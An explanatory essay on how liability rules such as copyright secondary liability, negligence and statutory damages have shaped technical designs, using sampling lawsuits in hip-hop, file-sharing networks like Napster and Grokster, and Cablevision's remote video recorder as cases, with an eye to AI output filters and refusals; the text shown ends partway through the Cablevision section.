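# How liability rules have reshaped technical designs, and what that predicts for AI

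## How can a rule about who pays for harm change what engineers build?

A liability rule determines who must pay, or stop, when a product or service causes harm or infringes a right. Such rules seldom specify what an engineer must build. They make certain outcomes expensive, and a company that expects the expense can often avoid it by changing the product. Record producers, programmers of file-sharing software, web hosts and makers of medical devices have all worked under this pressure, and developers of AI systems work under it now. Many of them filter model outputs, train models to refuse some requests, or track where training data came from. Whether companies would keep such designs if the legal threat eased depends partly on how liability led to them.

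### The legal vocabulary

Direct liability means being legally responsible for one's own act. For example, someone who photocopies a novel and sells the copies directly infringes the author's copyright. Secondary liability means being legally responsible for someone else's act, such as a customer's. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the two forms of secondary liability in US copyright law.

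A defendant is vicariously liable for an infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. American judges have long explained this rule by comparing a dance hall owner with a landlord, and the Fourth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, did so again in an opinion reprinted in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The hall owner is liable when a band plays songs without permission, because the owner controls the premises and the songs bring in customers. A landlord who collects a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable for the tenant's copying. The two differ in how they charge and how much control they have, and a company can redesign both.

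Contributory infringement rests on intent. For example, courts have held an agency liable for knowingly advertising infringing works. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine in a case that record companies brought against Cox Communications, an internet provider whose subscribers downloaded pirated music. A company is now liable on this ground only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, not merely because it knew that some customers infringe.

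Liability rules also differ in whether they require fault. Under negligence, people are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, as when a speeding driver hits a pedestrian. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so a firm that blasts rock with explosives pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents*, by the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2005), describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities. Copyright infringement is close to strict liability. Infringers who had no reason to suspect they were infringing can get their damages reduced, but most still owe something.

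Safe harbours and immunities limit how much liability affects design. A safe harbour protects a service that meets listed conditions. To qualify for one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an internet provider must, among other conditions, adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Immunity does not depend on such conditions. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, shields a website from most defamation claims over its users' posts, whether or not it moderates them.

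Besides awarding money, courts can issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop, as when a judge forbids a publisher to keep selling a book that copies another. For an engineer, an injunction can be a more serious threat than damages, because a company can't budget for it.

A physical product has a design defect when its plan is flawed, and injured people often show this by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, hurt his hand on a $179 Ryobi table saw and argued that the saw was defective because it lacked SawStop, a mechanism that stops the blade when it touches flesh. The jury awarded $1.5 million, and Judge Torruella upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011).

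### Paying afterwards and obeying beforehand

Regulation also changes designs, but it is enforced differently. A fire inspector checks restaurants for sprinklers whether or not they have ever had a fire, while a court hearing a negligence claim checks only after one. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates the difference with an example in which checking one restaurant costs $500 and a restaurant with sprinklers still has a 1% risk of fire. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant, while checking only those that burn costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

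Shavell argues that a negligence trial usually goes into more detail than a safety code because courts examine so few cases that they can look closely at each one. A negligence rule therefore covers many more of an engineer's choices, but it gives less guidance in advance. A restaurant can look up what a safety code requires it to install, but under a negligence rule it has to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

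Liability has known weaknesses, and most societies combine it with safety regulation. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that most AI risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Where regulators have not yet prescribed a design, the prospect of a lawsuit has more influence on what engineers build.

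### The comparison a developer makes

The classic statement of the choice comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

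A company can make the same comparison for itself, using the money it expects to pay in place of the injury to others. A precaution is then worth buying if it costs less than the payments it would avoid. In Shavell's restaurant example, sprinklers cost $2,000 and lower the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so they prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth having. Under a negligence rule they save the restaurant even more, cutting its expected payments from $4,000 to zero, because a restaurant that has installed them owes nothing if a fire happens anyway.

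Copyright makes the sums larger and much less certain. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), a copyright owner may choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The court sets these between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. It may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves it was innocent.

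In an invented example, a service faces a claim over 10,000 works and has a 10% chance of losing. It can halve that chance by installing a filter for $2 million.

| Award per work | Total if the service loses | Expected loss without filter | Expected loss with filter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | $7.5 million | $0.75 million | $0.375 million | $0.375 million |
| $30,000 | $300 million | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |
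| $150,000 | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $75 million | $75 million |

The filter costs more than it saves at the bottom of the range, but saves more than thirty-seven times its cost at the top. The break-even award is $4,000 a work, well inside the ordinary range, so the filter can be worth buying even if the service sees no risk of a finding of wilfulness. If the service expects the minimum award but sees a 2.2% chance that a lost suit would end at the maximum, the filter is worth roughly what it costs. Uncertainty about which row of the table applies can therefore determine whether the service adds a filter.

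Liability in real cases does vary this widely. The jury in the Cox case found 10,017 works infringed and awarded $99,830.29 for each, $1 billion in all. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious liability finding and ordered a new trial on damages, and in 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement either. An engineer planning Cox's network during the infringements of 2013 and 2014 could hardly have known how much liability to design for.

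The illustration is crude in ways that matter for design. It leaves out legal fees, which a company may have to bear even when it wins. It also assumes that the service could pay. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, so the filter reduces its expected loss by at most $0.5 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The design incentive also depends on how damages are counted. The award depends on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies made of each, so a filter that stops 99 of every 100 copies of a song may leave the minimum award for that song unchanged. This favours designs that keep a work out altogether over designs that only make copying rarer.

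Does an uncertain standard make companies too careful, or not careful enough? It can do either, as Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed with a short derivation. Let *x* be how risky a company's behaviour is, L(*x*) the expected harm it does to others, which it must pay for if a court finds against it, and F(*x*) the probability of such a finding. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

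[1 − F(*x*\*)] L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) L(*x*\*)

where the primes mark rates of increase. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects to escape paying for, and it encourages carelessness. The part after it is the extra chance of having to pay the whole bill, and it encourages caution. If the result is negative, the company will take more care than society would want.

Companies tend to be too cautious when damages for a slight violation are large and a small change in behaviour noticeably changes the odds in court. Statutory damages can be that large, because even the minimum award, multiplied across thousands of works, can far exceed the actual loss. This is the economic cause of over-blocking, which means removing or refusing lawful material to avoid liability. But where copyright owners rarely sue, or where a safer design would hardly affect the ruling, the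 same model predicts that companies will take too little care.

### Five responses, and designs that stay

A developer responding to the threat of liability has roughly five options. It can block the risky use, as Cox did when it temporarily suspended some subscribers' accounts. It can buy a licence in advance, as bars do to play recorded music and as record producers came to do for samples. It can keep records that help it show what it did and when, such as Cox's count of the complaints against each subscriber under its thirteen-strike policy. It can restructure the product so that the harm or the legal responsibility does not arise, as a saw maker does by building in a flesh-sensing brake. Or it can withdraw the product, which Ryobi accused Osorio's experts of wanting for all cheap portable table saws.

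A company's best response depends on the kind of liability it faces. Shavell points out that a negligence rule affects only the aspects of care that a court can observe and judge. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to sell fewer units. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, and may decide to drop a risky product line. One would therefore expect negligence to produce visible precautions and good paperwork, and strict liability to produce more product withdrawals.

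Liability can also hold a safer design back. SawStop's inventor, Stephen Gass, had shown the brake to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi, but no major manufacturer had adopted it by the time of the ruling. Osorio alleged that the manufacturers shared an understanding that if one of them fitted the brake, the rest would face greater liability for leaving it out. Ryobi instead objected to the brake's weight, its price, and false triggering in wet wood. Gass put the extra cost at less than $150 a saw. At $150, one verdict the size of Osorio's would equal the cost of brakes on 10,000 saws, so a company that expected fewer than one such verdict per 10,000 saws would save money by leaving the brakes off.

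Some of these responses are easy to reverse. Others show lock-in, meaning that a design persists after the rule that prompted it has weakened or gone. The causes can include sunk costs and contracts with third parties. The Cox ruling has created a test of lock-in. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that internet providers no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary liability. The Congressional Research Service reports that she concluded they have little reason to keep meeting the safe harbour's conditions. If they keep their termination policies anyway, it will be for some reason other than the threat of a lawsuit.

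### What counts as evidence that a rule caused a design

Shavell defines an action as a cause of a loss if some alternative action would have avoided it. By the same test, a liability rule caused a design if engineers would have built something else without the rule. Nobody can observe what they would have built, so the case for causation has to rest on indirect evidence, some of it stronger than the rest.

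Timing is the easiest evidence to establish, but also the easiest to read too much into. A design that appears soon after a ruling may be due more to cheaper computing or a new competitor, and a company with good lawyers may change its product before the court rules.

A comparison group helps show how much a rule changed conduct. It can be a similar product, company or country that the rule did not cover, or a different decision inside the same company. In the period at issue, Cox received 163,148 infringement notices from the record companies' agent and ended 32 subscriptions for breaches of its acceptable-use policy. It ended more than 600,000 for non-payment over the same period, so it was evidently able to disconnect customers. The written thirteen-strike policy alone would suggest that the safe harbour affected Cox's conduct far more than it did.

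Designers' statements can reveal motives that dates and counts cannot, especially in memos written before anyone sued. Statements made in court deserve more suspicion. For example, the theory that saw makers shunned the brake to protect one another came from a plaintiff seeking damages, and his main witness had invented the mechanism they turned down. The theory may still be true, but it needs independent evidence.

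The best evidence comes from a change in the rule. If a design disappears soon after the liability does, the liability very probably kept it in use. A design that outlasts the rule is harder to interpret. It may be locked in, or the company may have wanted it all along, and only the older evidence on timing, comparisons and motives can show which.

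## What did lawsuits over sampling do to the way records were made?

Hip-hop records let us check unusually directly whether a liability rule changed a design, because listeners can count the borrowed parts in each song. Digital sampling means copying sounds from an existing recording into a new one, often with a change of pitch or speed. Affordable samplers, which held up to 12 seconds of sound, arrived after 1984, according to *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014). Producers filled them with drum breaks, horn blasts and shouts from old soul and funk records, then played the sounds from a keyboard or looped them into a backing track. They mostly did this without a licence, according to *Thou Shalt Not Steal (Unless It's Only a Little)* (2025).

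### Two copyrights in one sample

A producer who samples a record often needs two licences, because the record carries two copyrights. Music publishers usually control the composition copyright, which protects the notes and words. Record companies usually control the recording copyright, which protects the sounds that particular musicians made in a studio.

US law has protected recordings separately from compositions only since 1971, and that protection does not cover imitations. A producer who hires a guitarist to replay a riff therefore needs permission for the composition but not for the recording.

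### What the courts ruled

The rapper Biz Markie built his song "Alone Again" on a sample of Gilbert O'Sullivan's piano ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)". The music scholar Claire McLeish (2023) recounts in *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* that Markie's lawyer said they had expected permission and would not have released the song had they known O'Sullivan objected. On 17 December 1991, Kevin Duffy, a federal judge in New York, ruled against Markie and his record company in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991). He opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal" and referred the case for criminal prosecution. Duffy also complained that the defendants wanted to be excused because stealing was rampant in the music business, according to the text published by George Washington University's law school.

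Duffy did not say how short a sample would have to be to escape liability, and a trial judge's decision did not bind other courts, so record companies had to guess which uncleared samples were legal. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised Duffy for laying down a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent. Mark Kemp, who has written on the decline of sampling, thinks the ruling created a culture of fear in the industry. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts too much caution when a standard is vague and penalties are heavy, and Willey reports that labels began clearing every sample before releasing an album. "Alone Again" is still not on sale. Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!* and used four samples on it, compared with 12 on the one before.

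In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Nashville, adopted a clear rule on sampling, which Judge Ralph Guy summed up as "Get a license or do not sample." The case, *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*, was one of 476 actions that the trial court had split from a single complaint of nearly 500 counts against about 800 defendants. It concerned the rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'", which a film company had used in a soundtrack. The song contained two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered in pitch and looped. The appeals court reversed the trial judge, who had thrown out the claim over the recording because no reasonable juror, even one who knew the band's music, would recognise the source.

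Guy relied on a few words of the Copyright Act, which lets anyone imitate a recording so long as the new one consists "entirely" of newly performed sounds. He inferred that a recording with any copied sound in it falls outside that permission. He added that the rule was easy to enforce and that nobody samples by accident. He also expected the market to keep licence fees down, since a producer could always re-record the passage instead. Charles Cronin, who comments on the case in the GW Law collection, calls the court's position startlingly bold and argues that the history of the statute does not support it. He notes that Guy's amended opinion left the trial court free to consider fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying.

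Eleven years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, disagreed in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). The case concerned a 0.23-second horn hit in Madonna's "Vogue". The song's producer, Shep Pettibone, had allegedly taken it from an earlier record of his, changed its key, cut it short and laid other instruments over it. The court held that copying from a recording is too slight to infringe copyright if an average audience would not recognise it, a test it already applied to compositions. It ruled for Madonna, though one judge dissented and sided with the Sixth Circuit. As of 2026 the Supreme Court had not settled the conflict, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2026).

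### How licence fees stack

One sample licence is affordable for many records, but licensing a collage of many samples can cost more than the record earns. For each sample, a publisher typically takes 15% to 50% of the ownership of the new song, according to *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*, an article from the law firm McPherson LLP. At 15% each, seven samples from different publishers would take 105% of the song. The owner of the sampled recording typically receives an advance of $5,000 to $10,000, plus 2 to 7 cents for each copy sold. Ten such samples would cost $50,000 to $100,000 in advances and 20 to 70 cents a copy, on top of the publishers' shares.

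*Creative License* (McLeod, DiCola and colleagues, 2011) compared hip-hop's most sample-heavy years with the licensing system that followed. Willey reports its estimates that, at later licence prices, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* would have lost $4.47 per copy and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* $7.87. In an interview quoted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive* (2011), McLeod put the total loss on *Paul's Boutique* at $20 million for 2.5 million copies, which roughly matches the per-copy figure.

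These estimates don't isolate the effect of the court rulings. McLeod said in the same interview that the Beastie Boys had cleared many of their samples in 1989, when rates were much lower because the industry had not yet seen what sampling was worth. The later increase in rates partly reflects the commercial success of hip-hop, and probably liability too, because an owner who can stop a release can ask for more money.

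Samples are hard to license for reasons besides price. A clearance expert whom Willey cites says that clearing a sample early is cheaper, but most owners want to hear the finished song before they agree. By then the producer may be unable to remove the sample without ruining the track. A single refusal can waste the money spent on all the other licences. The producer may also have to license older samples used in the sampled song. When Jay-Z used less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice in "Takeover", he had to license the samples in the rest of KRS-One's song as well, although none of them could be heard in his.

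### What changed in the songs

McLeish wanted to measure how sampling changed across hip-hop as a whole. An earlier study by the musicologist Amanda Sewell had followed five admired acts over ten years and found that their average peaked at 4.1 samples a song in 1989. McLeish objected that four of the five were known for sampling more than their contemporaries. She chose about 50 songs a year from three *Billboard* charts for 1988 to 1993, so her list included pop-rap hits by performers such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice. She identified the samples mainly through WhoSampled, a fan-maintained database, which she checked against album notes and her own listening.

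She then sorted the samples by function, using categories from Sewell. Structural samples repeat throughout a song and form its groove. Surface samples are brief sounds on top of the groove, such as a James Brown grunt or a blast of brass. Lyric samples contain recognisable words.

Songs with very large numbers of samples stopped appearing. Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988) had 23 identifiable samples, the most in the corpus, and N.W.A.'s "100 Miles and Runnin'" (1990) had 17. The maximum was 14 in 1991 and 11 in 1992, and no song in the corpus from after the Grand Upright ruling had more than 15. By 1993 the average was 2.5 samples.

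Performers who had never sampled much changed far less, as McLeish's case studies show:

| Act or producer | Before the 1991 ruling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Enemy | "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988): 23 samples | "I Stand Accused" (1994): 4 samples |
| DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince | "Parents Just Don't Understand" (1988): 2 samples | "I'm Looking for the One" (1993): 1 sample |
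| Dr. Dre, as producer | "100 Miles and Runnin'" (1990): 17 samples | "What's My Name?" (1993): 2 samples and 7 re-performed passages |

The mix of samples also changed. Structural samples rose from about 40% of the total in 1988 to 59% in 1993, while surface samples fell to 7.38%. Sampling remained almost universal, and songs with no samples were rarer in 1993 than in 1988. This surprised McLeish, who had expected their share to jump after the ruling.

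Licensing costs help explain this pattern. Fees vary with a sample's length and importance, but a one-beat horn blast can require the same search for owners and the same two negotiations as a groove that runs through the whole song. A producer who has to economise will drop the horn blast and keep the groove. McLeish found that producers also reused samples they had paid for. Throughout "What's My Name?", for example, Dr. Dre repeated a sample of George Clinton saying "the bomb!"

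*Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music* (Watson, 2024) found much the same with a separate dataset. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision, almost entirely because songs that used samples used fewer of them, while the probability that a new song would contain any sample hardly changed. The fall was largest among the most prominent artists, and producers drew on a less diverse range of older music.

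Both studies could overstate the decline, because researchers can count only the samples that someone has identified. Willey points out that producers who can't afford a licence may edit, layer or distort a sample to disguise its source. If they did so more often after 1991, some of the samples missing from the counts were still on the records but harder to recognise.

### Re-recording as a way round the licence

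Many producers hired musicians to replay the passages they wanted. A re-performed passage needs a licence only for the composition, so producers did not have to negotiate with the recording's owner or pay that owner a fee. By 1993, 60% of the songs in McLeish's corpus contained at least one re-performed passage. As in product design, producers had changed the product to avoid a liability, in this case the one for using the recording.

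Hip-hop musicians were re-recording parts of older songs long before the sampling lawsuits. "Rapper's Delight", the first rap single to reach the US top 40, was built in 1979 on a replayed version of Chic's "Good Times", and one of the writers of "Good Times" threatened to sue, which led to a change in the credits. The later lawsuits gave producers a new reason to use a technique they already knew. Dr. Dre also came to prefer re-recording because it let him control every sound separately, so he would have had reason to continue even if sample licences had become cheap.

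Re-recording was an imperfect substitute for sampling. Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, said that a guitar taken from a record hits harder than one recorded in the studio, because it carries the compression and equalisation of the original production. His complaint weakens Judge Guy's argument that the option of re-recording keeps licence fees down. The cost of a studio session limits the fee only if the producer would be equally happy with a copy. A producer who wants the sound of the old record will pay more, so its owner can charge more.

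### How much of the change did the law cause?

Heavy sampling in McLeish's corpus had already declined before Duffy's ruling, which the usual story credits for the change. No song from 1991 had more than 14 samples, and almost all of that year came before the decision. Public Enemy's lead rapper, Chuck D, later said that the group "had to change our whole style" by 1991 because defending a claim was too expensive. If so, the threat of lawsuits was already changing the music. Chuck D was a vocal critic of those lawsuits and was speaking years afterwards, but his account would explain why the decline began before the ruling.

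Fashion is the main rival explanation. By 1993 much mainstream hip-hop was gangsta rap, with its lyrics about street crime. Its offshoot G-funk tended to use smooth synthesisers and deep bass rather than a crowded collage of samples. Dr. Dre's *The Chronic*, which appeared a year after the ruling, had many imitators, and McLeish hears its influence even in Public Enemy's later work. Some songs would surely have become sparser without the lawsuits.

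But gangsta rap did not start out sparse, since "100 Miles and Runnin'" contains 17 samples. Dr. Dre moved towards live instruments and synthesisers when samples were becoming expensive, and this avoided the fees for recordings. The law may therefore have helped to create the fashion that is offered as an alternative explanation for the decline in sampling.

McLeish's figures can't separate these causes because US copyright law applied to every song she counted, leaving her no comparison group. She acknowledges that correlation is not causation, though she is confident that the ruling played an important role. In her master's thesis, *All Samples Cleared!*, Brandão Saúde (2020) looked for a break in the trend in chart songs from 1990 to 1993. She could not establish an effect of the ruling on the number of samples or on the share of re-performed passages. Such a test can miss a gradual change,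 and her data begin when some producers may already have been adjusting. Still, her result counts against the idea that the ruling ended the collages suddenly.

Watson's results favour a legal cause, though not decisively. If each sample costs more, producers should use fewer per song without giving up sampling, and prominent artists have the most to lose from a lawsuit. A change in taste could also reduce the number of samples per song, but it is less clear why it would affect the most prominent artists most.

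The best comparison comes from much older music. Didwania (2018), in *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, examined how often musicians reused works from the early twentieth century before and after their copyrights expired. After allowing for differences between songs and changes in reuse from year to year, she found that copyright appeared to cut reuse to less than half of what it would have been in the public domain. When she repeated the analysis with false expiry dates two, five and ten years too early or too late, the results suggested that the real expiry had an immediate effect. Her study does not measure the effect of Duffy's 1991 ruling, but it shows reuse rising when the legal restriction ends, which a change in hip-hop fashion can't explain. Copyright liability very probably made the collages rarer, but how much of that was due to the ruling remains uncertain.

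### Clearance after 2016

There is little sign that tiny samples returned to records after the "Vogue" decision, though the evidence is indirect. If fear of liability had been the only thing keeping them off, they should have begun to return. According to Tracklib's *State of Sampling*, no song in the top 100 of 2018 had more than four samples, and the one with four, Drake's "In My Feelings", had all of them licensed. For 2021, Tracklib's *State of Sampling 2021* (2021) counted 111 samples in the 89 charting songs that used any, or about 1.25 each. Tracklib sells sample licences, and its counts cover all genres and miss short samples that nobody noticed. *Dream machine* (2026) still describes the Sixth Circuit's rule as having defined clearance for twenty years.

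Record companies had good reasons to stay cautious. They sell the same song in Tennessee and in California, so a company that relied on the Ninth Circuit's ruling might still be sued under the stricter rule. Even if it won, it might have to pay its own legal fees. The Ninth Circuit set aside an award of fees to Madonna's side because it was reasonable to sue on a theory that another appeals court had accepted. Carter's *Statutorily Stifling* calls the defences samplers must rely on "often-situational", which makes them a poor basis for planning an album.

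The 2016 ruling also protects only snippets that listeners would not recognise. It does not cover the long, recognisable passages that producers were already spending their licence money on by 1993. Because the Sixth Circuit's rule still stands, labels have a legal reason to pay for clearance, so the fact that they still do so is weak evidence of lock-in.

They also have a commercial reason to keep the system going, because licences bring in money. In 2025 Universal and Warner signed agreements with AI song generators as well, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). *Sampling Increases Music Sales* argues that companies relying on questionable precedent expanded the market for sample licences and unintentionally weakened the fair use defence. In fair use cases, courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. If other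 producers routinely pay for samples, the owner can point to a lost fee as harm. So when a cautious label buys a licence it may not have needed, it becomes a little harder for the next producer to argue that sampling without one is fair use.

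## Why were file-sharing networks and remote video recorders built so strangely?

Producers who re-recorded a riff changed the music to avoid paying for the original recording. Some technology companies went further and designed entire networks to fit the wording of a court ruling, even when this made their products less reliable or more expensive to run. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) compared the programmers of file-sharing software to tax lawyers, who look for places where a law's rules fall short of its aims.

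### The rule that protected the video recorder

Film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because buyers used it to copy television programmes. Wu notes that the studios named one viewer in their complaint but asked for nothing from him. Their target was Sony, which they accused of secondary infringement.

The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) and explained its reasoning again in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Most owners of Sony's video recorder taped programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. There was no evidence that Sony had set out to promote unlawful taping, so the only remaining ground for liability was that it sold the recorders knowing that some buyers would infringe copyright. The Court held that this was not enough when a product was "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses".

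The justices took this rule from patent law, which lets a company sell an ordinary component even if some buyers will build it into an infringing device. In a separate opinion in the Grokster case, Justice Stephen Breyer valued the rule for its clarity, because inventors can tell in advance whether they may sell a product and judges don't have to decide technical questions on which engineers disagree. He thought it protects photocopiers and search engines but not descramblers, even though they could in theory be used lawfully.

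Sony had no control over how customers used a Betamax once they had taken it home. An internet company that stays connected to its users has more control over what they do, and much of the later litigation depended on that difference.

### How Napster's index made it liable

Early music websites kept songs on their own servers, which made them easy to sue and easy to overload. Napster, released as a test version in June 1999, left the songs on its users' hard drives. Users logged in to Napster's server and searched a central index of the songs other users were offering. The server then helped the two users' computers connect, and the file went directly from one to the other. Napster called itself a listing service because it never held the music.

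Napster's central index kept searches fast even with, by one estimate, 26 million users in February 2001. But the 18 record companies that sued Napster in December 1999 could also use the index to prove both forms of secondary liability.

Contributory infringement, as courts then understood it, required knowledge of the infringement. The record companies sent Napster notices listing thousands of infringing files and then showed that users could still download them. Vicarious liability depended on how much control Napster had over its users. Everyone had to go through Napster's server, so the company could have blocked those who offered infringing files. The Ninth Circuit reached that conclusion in 2001, treating Napster like a dance hall owner who controls the premises rather than a landlord who leaves them to a tenant. The company later went bankrupt.

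### Removing the index

Wu argues that people who dislike a law can either try to change it or try to avoid it. He gives the example of a driver who would gain $50 from speeding but faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected fine is $100, so the driver obeys the limit. With a perfect radar detector that costs $40, the driver could speed and come out $10 ahead. A campaign to repeal the limit might cost $100,000, or just $1 each for 100,000 drivers. But drivers who didn't pay would benefit too, so most would leave the cost to others.

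Lobbying to change a law suits small, organised groups such as record companies, which won stronger copyright laws in the 1990s. Large, unorganised groups such as music listeners find it easier to avoid the law. Each listener who installed file-sharing software got free music at once, without having to persuade anyone else to join a campaign.

Avoidance can mean breaking a law with less chance of punishment, or getting the forbidden result by lawful means, which the legal philosopher Leo Katz calls "avoision". File sharing involved both. Listeners who copied songs broke the law and relied on not being sued, while the software companies hoped their own conduct was legal.

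Copyright was especially easy to avoid this way because its owners had nearly always enforced it against intermediaries, such as publishers and record manufacturers. Wu found hardly any cases against people who copied at home before the 1990s. If a network had no intermediary, copyright owners would have to sue its users one by one.

Two programmers at a subsidiary of AOL, the internet provider, released such a design in March 2000 under the name Gnutella. AOL quickly stopped the project, but volunteers continued it. Each computer sent its searches to the computers it was connected to, which passed them on until they reached someone with the file. Nobody kept an index or owned the network. The release came three months after the record companies sued Napster and before any court had ruled against it, so in this case the threat of liability was enough to influence the design.

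The design that protected Gnutella legally also made it perform poorly. In July 2000 a court ordered Napster to stop the infringement, and thousands of its users tried to move to Gnutella. The network crashed and was unusable for more than a month because it could not send more of the traffic to the computers that could handle it. Gnutella also could not make anyone contribute. Researchers at Xerox found in 2000 that almost 70% of users shared no files, while 1% of the computers supplied nearly half of all responses.

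FastTrack, which Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis created later that year, was a compromise. Its software picked out users with fast connections and turned their computers into "supernodes", which kept temporary indexes of the files on nearby machines. Searches went from one supernode to another. The network still had indexes, but they were on users' computers and no company ran them. By late 2001 FastTrack had 2 to 4 million people online at a time, whereas Gnutella rarely had more than 500,000 in the first half of 2002.

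Several companies gave listeners access to these networks. Zennström and Friis offered KaZaA, Grokster licensed FastTrack from them, and StreamCast's Morpheus used first FastTrack and then Gnutella. Some of these companies also moved where US courts could not easily reach them. KaZaA's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which Wu describes as noted for having no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

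The Napster ruling had made it legally risky for developers to have control over users, which discouraged useful maintenance as well as policing. Two Gnutella programs, BearShare and LimeWire, began to block requests from people who shared nothing. This made the network work better, but Wu warned that it might make the developers easier to sue, because it suggested that they had some control over the network.

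The new architecture at first protected the companies in court. Film studios and record companies sued the FastTrack companies in October 2001. In 2003 Judge Stephen Wilson ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, finding that their users could keep sharing files with little or no interruption if both companies closed and switched off all their computers. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music piracy case in which a court had shielded the makers of file-sharing software.

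### Inducement and the missing filters

The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in June 2005. It left the Sony rule unchanged and focused instead on the companies' intent. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. A plaintiff can prove that aim from what the company said or from other steps it took to encourage infringement.

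The studios had plenty of such evidence. StreamCast's managers had written about capturing Napster's users if a court closed it down, and its chief technology officer had said that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. Grokster had made its site appear in web searches for "Napster". Both companies had helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films. A statistician working for the studios estimated that nearly 90% of the files on FastTrack were copyrighted.

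Neither company had tried to develop a filter. The Ninth Circuit had thought this irrelevant because the companies had no duty to monitor their users. But the Supreme Court treated the missing filters as further evidence that the companies meant to help people infringe. It gave similar weight to their advertising income, which rose with use. It added in a footnote, however, that without other evidence of intent, a court could not find a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses.

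The footnote protected developers less than it might seem to, and after 2005 a file-sharing company took a legal risk whether or not it filtered. Goldman (2005), in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, listed the missing filters among the facts that made the decision troublesome as a precedent. Few companies can be certain that no employee has ever written a careless email about piracy, and the lack of a filter makes such an email look worse. Adding a filter reduces that risk, but it also shows that the company can control what its users do, which is what had ruined Napster.

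It was also unclear whether a filter would have worked. The studios and several companies that sold filters told the Court that adding one to Grokster would be easy. Grokster said it would be difficult and inefficient, and a group of computer science professors, who seemed to Breyer to have no stake in the case, agreed. A court that required filters would have had to decide who was right.

In *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, Seltzer asks whether decentralising after Napster was inducement or sensible risk management. The Court mostly avoided the question because the companies' words and conduct were enough evidence of inducement without it. The trial court later found that StreamCast had induced infringement. It remained unsettled whether the same software would have been lawful if its owners had been more discreet. Breyer and two other justices thought that the Sony rule protected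 it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought the evidence of lawful uses was too weak to support that conclusion, and the remaining three joined neither opinion.

### A separate copy for every viewer

Television engineers had a different problem, which was the copyright owner's exclusive right to perform a work publicly. Under US law, this includes transmitting a programme to the public, even if people receive it in different places and at different times. A company that records a programme once and streams it to anyone who asks would normally need a licence.

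In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that customers would operate from home, with their recordings stored on the company's servers. Cablevision gave each customer a separate storage space and made a separate recording for each person who requested one, although the obvious design was to keep one recording of each programme and play it to every customer who wanted it. Customers also had to request a recording before the programme went out, as they would with a recorder at home.

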